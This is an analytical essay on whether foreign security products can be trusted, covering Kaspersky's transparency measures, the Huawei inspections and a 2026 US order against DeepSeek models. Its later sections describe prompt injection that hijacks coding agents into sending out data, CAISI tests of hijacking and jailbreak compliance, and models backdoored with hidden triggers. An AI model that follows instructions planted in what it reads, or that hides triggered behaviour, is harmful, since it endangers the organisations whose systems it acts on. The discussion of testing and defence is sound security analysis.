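Kaspersky responded to the accusations by launching its Global Transparency Initiative in late 2017. Under the initiative, the company moved the storage and processing of much of its customers' threat data to Switzerland, opened centres where governments and business customers can review its source code, and hired outside auditors.

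Processing data in Switzerland makes it harder for the Russian state to seize a server or read traffic at a Russian internet provider. It helps less if engineers in Moscow can log in to the Swiss servers, because an order to those engineers would have the same effect as a raid on a data centre in Russia. Inspectors would have to check who can access the data as well as where it is stored.

A source-code review can uncover an openly written backdoor or an undisclosed function for fetching files. Reviewers also need to confirm that the code they read produces the program customers receive. Even then, they could miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. An antivirus program is supposed to fetch suspicious files, so reviewers would have no reason to object to a function that does this. Whether the company abuses that function depends on signatures, which change daily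 and keep changing after the review ends.

Audits of the company's procedures partly address this. According to Kaspersky's report on the NSA files, its analysts write signatures but a separate group reviews and releases them. An auditor can check whether staff follow that rule. This separation would make it hard for one corrupt employee to act alone, but it would protect much less against an order from the company's leadership. An auditor's opinion also covers only the period and systems examined.

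Kaspersky also argues that competitors and outside researchers constantly analyze its signatures, so somebody would have spotted an improper one. This is a good argument that no improper signature went to every customer, but these analysts would probably miss a command sent to a single computer because they would never receive it. A public log of every update would reduce this risk if customers' computers refused any update missing from it. The log would expose updates aimed at particular customers, though somebody would still have to study what the ordinary updates did.

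The initiative also includes legal reassurance, but here the company overstates its case. Kaspersky says Hober's legal opinion found that the FSB may ask the company to cooperate but that it "is not obliged to do so", although Hober concedes a general duty to assist.

### Why Commerce rejected the safeguards

Kaspersky offered the Commerce Department further safeguards in its written defence of January 2024, including two that would have changed the staffing and operations of its American business. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that these two changes would do little while the American business stayed connected to the rest of the company, because employees abroad, including in Russia, would keep their technical access to customers' systems.

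The department considered the other technical and operational proposals individually and then together. It found none of them "completely effective" at protecting customers' data, partly because they did not adequately address weaknesses that might enter the code during design, most of which happens outside the United States. It also found that they would not stop Kaspersky from deliberately withholding a signature or misusing its access to the kernel.

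Kaspersky replied that the department lacked enough facts to justify a ban, and the department answered that the company had produced no new evidence. Because the details are in the confidential appendix, outsiders cannot tell how good the rejected proposals were.

No antivirus company could meet the standard of "completely effective", but the department's objection about withheld signatures is hard to answer. Inspectors can examine what a company sends, and independent laboratories can compare how quickly products detect new malware. Neither would reveal that one power station had received a signature two days late. Inspection can therefore reduce a customer's need to trust Kaspersky, but it cannot remove that need for a customer who fears the Russian state.

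### Why the research remained legal

The department exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, security training and consulting from the ban, including advice on responding to break-ins, provided they are "purely informational or educational in nature". This fits its view that the quality of Kaspersky's products does not determine whether they pose a strategic risk. The department saw the danger in the company's continuing access to American computers, which a written report does not provide.

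Readers can also check a report before acting on it, and others can publicly correct its errors. Apple could test Kaspersky's claims about the iPhone on its own hardware, and Martin could correct the researchers' interpretation because they had published the details. Antivirus customers, by contrast, have to trust each update as it arrives. Russian security firms recognized early on that this difference mattered commercially. In 2018 a specialist at Group-IB, a competitor that hunted Russian hackers, said the company did better abroad because it could not collect any data.

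Some risk remains. Customers who ask Kaspersky's analysts for help reveal what they are worried about. A company that loads Kaspersky's lists of malicious addresses straight into its firewall trusts Kaspersky more than someone who only reads its research, because a false entry could block a legitimate service. Kaspersky could also publish only what suits Moscow, leaving out Russian operations or describing them vaguely.

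Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) attributed the Coruna kit's use against Ukrainian iPhone users to a suspected Russian espionage group. Kaspersky, summarising Google's findings, wrote only of "other attackers" in Ukraine. The omission looks selective, but Kaspersky did not name a country behind the Equation Group either, and its Coruna post directed readers to Google's work. One blog post cannot establish a pattern. A fair test would count how often several firms report on each country's hackers and allow for where their customers are, since a firm mostly sees attacks on its own users. Defenders can guard against such bias by reading several firms' reports.

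Shutting out Kaspersky's research as well as its software would deprive defenders of some useful information. Kaspersky has many customers in Russia and the Middle East, where Western firms probably see less. The Chrome attack of 2025 was aimed at people in Russia, yet Google's fix protected Chrome users everywhere. Other firms make discoveries too, and Google and iVerify published on Coruna first. Banning only the software also limits Kaspersky's research, because the telemetry that worries governments helps the company find new attacks. Americans may still read its reports, but KSN can no longer operate on their computers, so Kaspersky is now less likely to discover attacks aimed mainly at them.

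## Huawei, DeepSeek and the test for foreign AI models

For almost ten years, Britain let Huawei sell to British phone networks while outsiders checked its code, roughly the arrangement Kaspersky later offered through its transparency centres. The United States did not try this. Both countries eventually excluded Huawei, and neither published proof that China had spied through its equipment.

### The Huawei precedent

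Huawei makes the base stations, routers and switches that carry phone and internet traffic. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker, directly threatened American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled in a report on Chinese AI that small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked.

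In August 2018, Congress restricted federal purchasing of Huawei and ZTE equipment through section 889 of the annual defence authorisation act. From August 2019, federal agencies could not buy systems that relied on the equipment, and from August 2020 they could not contract with companies that used it themselves. The section exempts equipment that can neither route users' traffic nor inspect it, so the ban depends on what the equipment can access as well as where it comes from. Huawei sued, arguing, as Kaspersky had, that the law was a bill of attainder. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020, relying heavily on the Kaspersky ruling. Kaspersky was therefore the earlier precedent in the American courts, although people usually cite Huawei as the precedent for excluding foreign technology.

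Other restrictions went beyond federal purchasing. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which cut the company off from much American technology. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale in the United States.

The legal argument centred on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help. In 2018 Huawei gave the Federal Communications Commission an opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities order an equipment maker to install backdoors or spyware. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that legal limits mean little if no court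 would enforce them against the state.

Hober and his critics had much the same dispute over Russian law, so the Huawei and Kaspersky cases differ little on legal compulsion.

### What the British inspectors found

Huawei's evaluation centre opened in Banbury, near Oxford, in 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the staff held British security clearances, and from 2014 a board led by British cyber security officials oversaw the work.

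The board's 2019 report severely criticised Huawei's engineering. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, inspectors found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The copies came from four versions of the library, some of them old and with publicly known flaws. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. A later version of the base station software had six copies. Inspectors also struggled to confirm that the source code they read produced the software running in British networks, which undermined the rest of their work. The board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risk in the long term.

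The National Cyber Security Centre, the government body responsible for the technical judgement, said it did not believe the defects in Huawei's code came from Chinese state interference. That seems right, since a saboteur would want one reliable way in and would gain little from dozens of outdated libraries that any criminal could attack. But poor code also makes sabotage harder to detect, because a deliberate flaw would look like the accidental ones.

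In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks and cap its share of the rest. Six months later it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. It did so because new American export rules had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of checking products redesigned around substitutes. Inspectors had not found a backdoor in the meantime. Britain's experience shows that inspection can find bad engineering, but that it depends on a product staying stable enough to inspect. It doesn't show that inspection fails to catch spying.

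Huawei's access also differed from Kaspersky's in ways that make Kaspersky harder to supervise. A hostile maker of base stations might learn who is talking to whom, or shut the network down, but it could read little of the traffic because it is often encrypted. Antivirus software can read the files on a customer's computer. Phone companies can also test updates to their network equipment before installing them, which antivirus customers rarely do.

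Network equipment, however, is harder and more expensive to replace than antivirus software. A customer can usually switch antivirus products in days or weeks. Congress has approved about $5 billion to help American carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the British government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The difficulty of removing equipment is a good reason to decide about it early, but it doesn't make the equipment more dangerous.

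### The DeepSeek order

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run the models on their own machines. It also offers them through its own app and servers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security disclosed a FASCSA order, the same kind it used against Acronis, requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had.

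The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That could include an American company's product that contains a DeepSeek model, though it is less clear whether it covers a model merely trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Agencies had to remove the products immediately or seek an exception, whereas they had 180 days for Acronis. The order excludes national security systems, where a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek's use. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not bind private businesses or individuals.

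Press accounts differ on when the department issued the order. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reported a letter of 26 June from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin. But the signed order in the appendix to Federal Register notice 2026-21447 gives 24 July 2026 as its original release date, and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) noted that the public order does not explain the difference. The July date is the better one to use because it is printed on the order. Counting from then, the 60-day period for requesting exceptions ended around 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared.

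Most of the stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Users must provide personal information to open an account, and the service may track their devices. Officials might also enter sensitive information in a prompt. The order adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites outside research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order reports no confirmed breach, according to EconoTimes. Johnson observed that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

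Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, replied that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing tech and trade issues", according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026). She spoke for the government, not DeepSeek, and did not address whether Chinese agencies could obtain users' data. The Dispute Index also noted that the order reaches further than its discussion of DeepSeek's own servers, which matters because the risk depends heavily on how someone uses the model.

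### One model used in three ways

Suppose a programmer at a hospital wants a DeepSeek model to fix a bug in the software that schedules operations.

If she pastes the code into DeepSeek's app, the app sends the code and her account details to servers in China. The Chinese government could ask DeepSeek for both. DeepSeek could also change the model at any time, for everyone or only for her, and she would have no way to tell. DeepSeek could not act directly on the hospital's systems, but it could give her bad code to install. Flaws in the app could also expose her phone. This case closely resembles Kaspersky's, except that the app has far less access to the device than an antivirus program does.

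If the hospital downloads the weights and runs them on a computer with no network connection, nothing typed into the model can reach China. DeepSeek cannot alter the copy, because the weights stay the same until the hospital replaces them, and the model cannot act on anything because it only produces text. The model might still write insecure code, and the download might contain malware. Weights are only numbers, but some older file formats can run hidden commands when a computer loads them, and so can any program supplied with the weights. Safer formats and an ordinary code review remove most of the malware risk.

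In the last case, the hospital puts the downloaded model inside a coding agent, a program that lets the model read files, run commands and use the internet. DeepSeek still cannot log in or change the weights. But the model could issue a command that sends data out, and the agent can act on the hospital's systems with whatever permissions it has. To exploit this, the Chinese government would have to train the behaviour into the model in advance or plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent later reads. Other hackers could plant such instructions too. The worst arrangement is an agent that sends its requests to DeepSeek's servers, because the government could then obtain the data, change the model's behaviour and steer the agent's actions.

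The order treats these cases alike. This may be sensible for the government's own computers, because a simple rule is easier to enforce and agencies may not know which arrangement a contractor uses. But the order's published reasons support banning the app much better than banning the offline copy, and unlike section 889, the order has no exemption for products that cannot see or send anyone's data.

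American companies mostly seem to use Chinese models without using the developers' own services. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on three such companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

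The chairs worried more about dependence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they compared Chinese models to Huawei's equipment and warned that removing them later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building American open-weight alternatives. Their own evidence makes the comparison look somewhat strained. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 to run each, and estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. That would be disruptive, but it wouldn't require work on cell towers. The comparison would be stronger if American developers stopped offering good open-weight models, because companies would then have nothing similar to switch to.

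### Why publishing the weights is not like publishing source code

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but reviewers cannot read them the way Kaspersky's visitors read source code. People write source code as instructions, so a reviewer can find a line that copies a file and follow where the file goes. DeepSeek's R1 model consists of 671 billion numbers that training adjusted automatically. No single number contains the instruction to write careless code or to obey a stranger's email, and researchers can only partly work out what groups of numbers do. In practice, evaluators learn about a model by running it on many inputs and examining the outputs.

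Tests like these only sample the model's behaviour, so good results cannot rule out a hidden trigger. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a chosen phrase or date appears in the input.

Weights have one advantage over antivirus software such as Kaspersky's. Everyone can download the same file, check that their copy matches and keep it for years. A hostile developer could not quietly send a different version to one hospital, and if someone found a flaw in 2028, others could still confirm it.

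### What tests of Chinese models have found

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones. In one test, evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

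This looks like an ordinary weakness. A developer that put less effort into training its model to ignore planted instructions would get the same result, and the flaw helps any attacker, including one targeting a Chinese company. The result of CAISI's test of plainly harmful requests also appears to reflect an ordinary weakness. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

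CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This was probably intentional, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But the purpose was to control the content of the models' answers, which is different from attacking a customer's computer.

The hardest result to interpret came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, in November 2025. Its researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied the background details, sometimes mentioning subjects that are politically sensitive in China. They ran the downloaded model themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the answers, and repeated each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. Another AI model graded the code. Without any sensitive detail, R1 produced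 vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. The model refused 45 percent of requests involving Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggested that training the model to express approved political views had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its programming. A side effect seems more plausible than sabotage, because a saboteur would presumably want a more consistent effect, and one larger than eight percentage points. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but a Tibetan organisation that installed the code would be equally exposed either way. The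 19 percent figure matters more to most users, because it means they should review the model's code whatever the subject.

Neither tester is neutral. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and CrowdStrike sells security products. Their lack of neutrality is less of a problem than it is with the NSA files, because anyone can download the same models and repeat the tests. The numbers may be out of date, as DeepSeek released a newer model in April 2026. None of these results shows that the Chinese government has used a model against a customer.

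### The case for testing every supplier alike

People who want the same technical tests for everyone can point to expensive failures by American suppliers that a rule based on country of origin would not have prevented. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers slipped malicious code into an update of Orion, network software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers used it to get into American agencies. In July 2024 a routine CrowdStrike content update, roughly equivalent to an antivirus signature, was faulty and accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

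On this view, a government should publish a standard, test every product against it, and limit the damage any product can do. An agent might get access to one folder instead of the whole disk, reach only approved internet addresses, and need a person's permission before deleting anything. These limits work against a hijacked American model as well as a Chinese one, even if the tests missed something. Given CAISI's results, an agency that set a maximum hijacking rate would have excluded R1-0528 on its performance, and DeepSeek could have qualified by fixing the model.

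A published standard would also restrain officials. According to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, the executive branch labelled the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered agencies to phase out its model Claude, after a dispute with the Defense Department over the company's usage restrictions. The dispute was about terms of use, not a failed security test.

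Those who would exclude products by jurisdiction reply that a test shows how a product behaves today, while the danger is an order a government might give next year. The House chairs added that Chinese models can differ from others in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. John Moolenaar, one of the chairs, has a bill that would bar all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

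The argument about future orders is very strong against antivirus software and DeepSeek's app, because the company can change either product after the test. It is much weaker against a downloaded model, because a hospital's copy would stay the same even if Beijing gave DeepSeek an order tomorrow. To affect that copy, the order would have to come before the release, and the developer would have to hide the result from everyone who tests the model, without knowing who would use it or for what. That is possible, and perhaps worth worrying about in a power station. Because such an order could precede any release, each new version needs testing again, and an agency that upgrades automatically loses most of the benefit of a fixed copy.

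AI security tools are the hardest case because they give a model the kind of privileged access that antivirus software has. Such a tool might read a company's logs, decide that a computer is infected, disconnect it from the network and change its settings. Homeland Security's stated reason for excluding Acronis would apply to nearly any such product. If a company under Russian or Chinese jurisdiction runs the tool and sends its updates, the argument against Kaspersky applies almost unchanged, and testing does little to answer it.

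An American tool built on a downloaded Chinese model is different, since the American company controls the updates. But a security tool has to read what attackers write, including malware, phishing emails and log entries that an intruder can fill with instructions. This makes a model that is easy to hijack a particularly bad choice for a security tool, wherever the model comes from. Limiting what the tool can do helps less than it would elsewhere, because a tool that needs permission to isolate a computer may act too late, and one that can isolate computers by itself could shut down a hospital if an attacker fooled it. A buyer could let the model read and recommend freely, restrict its automatic actions to a few that staff can quickly undo, and test each new version against planted instructions before installing it.
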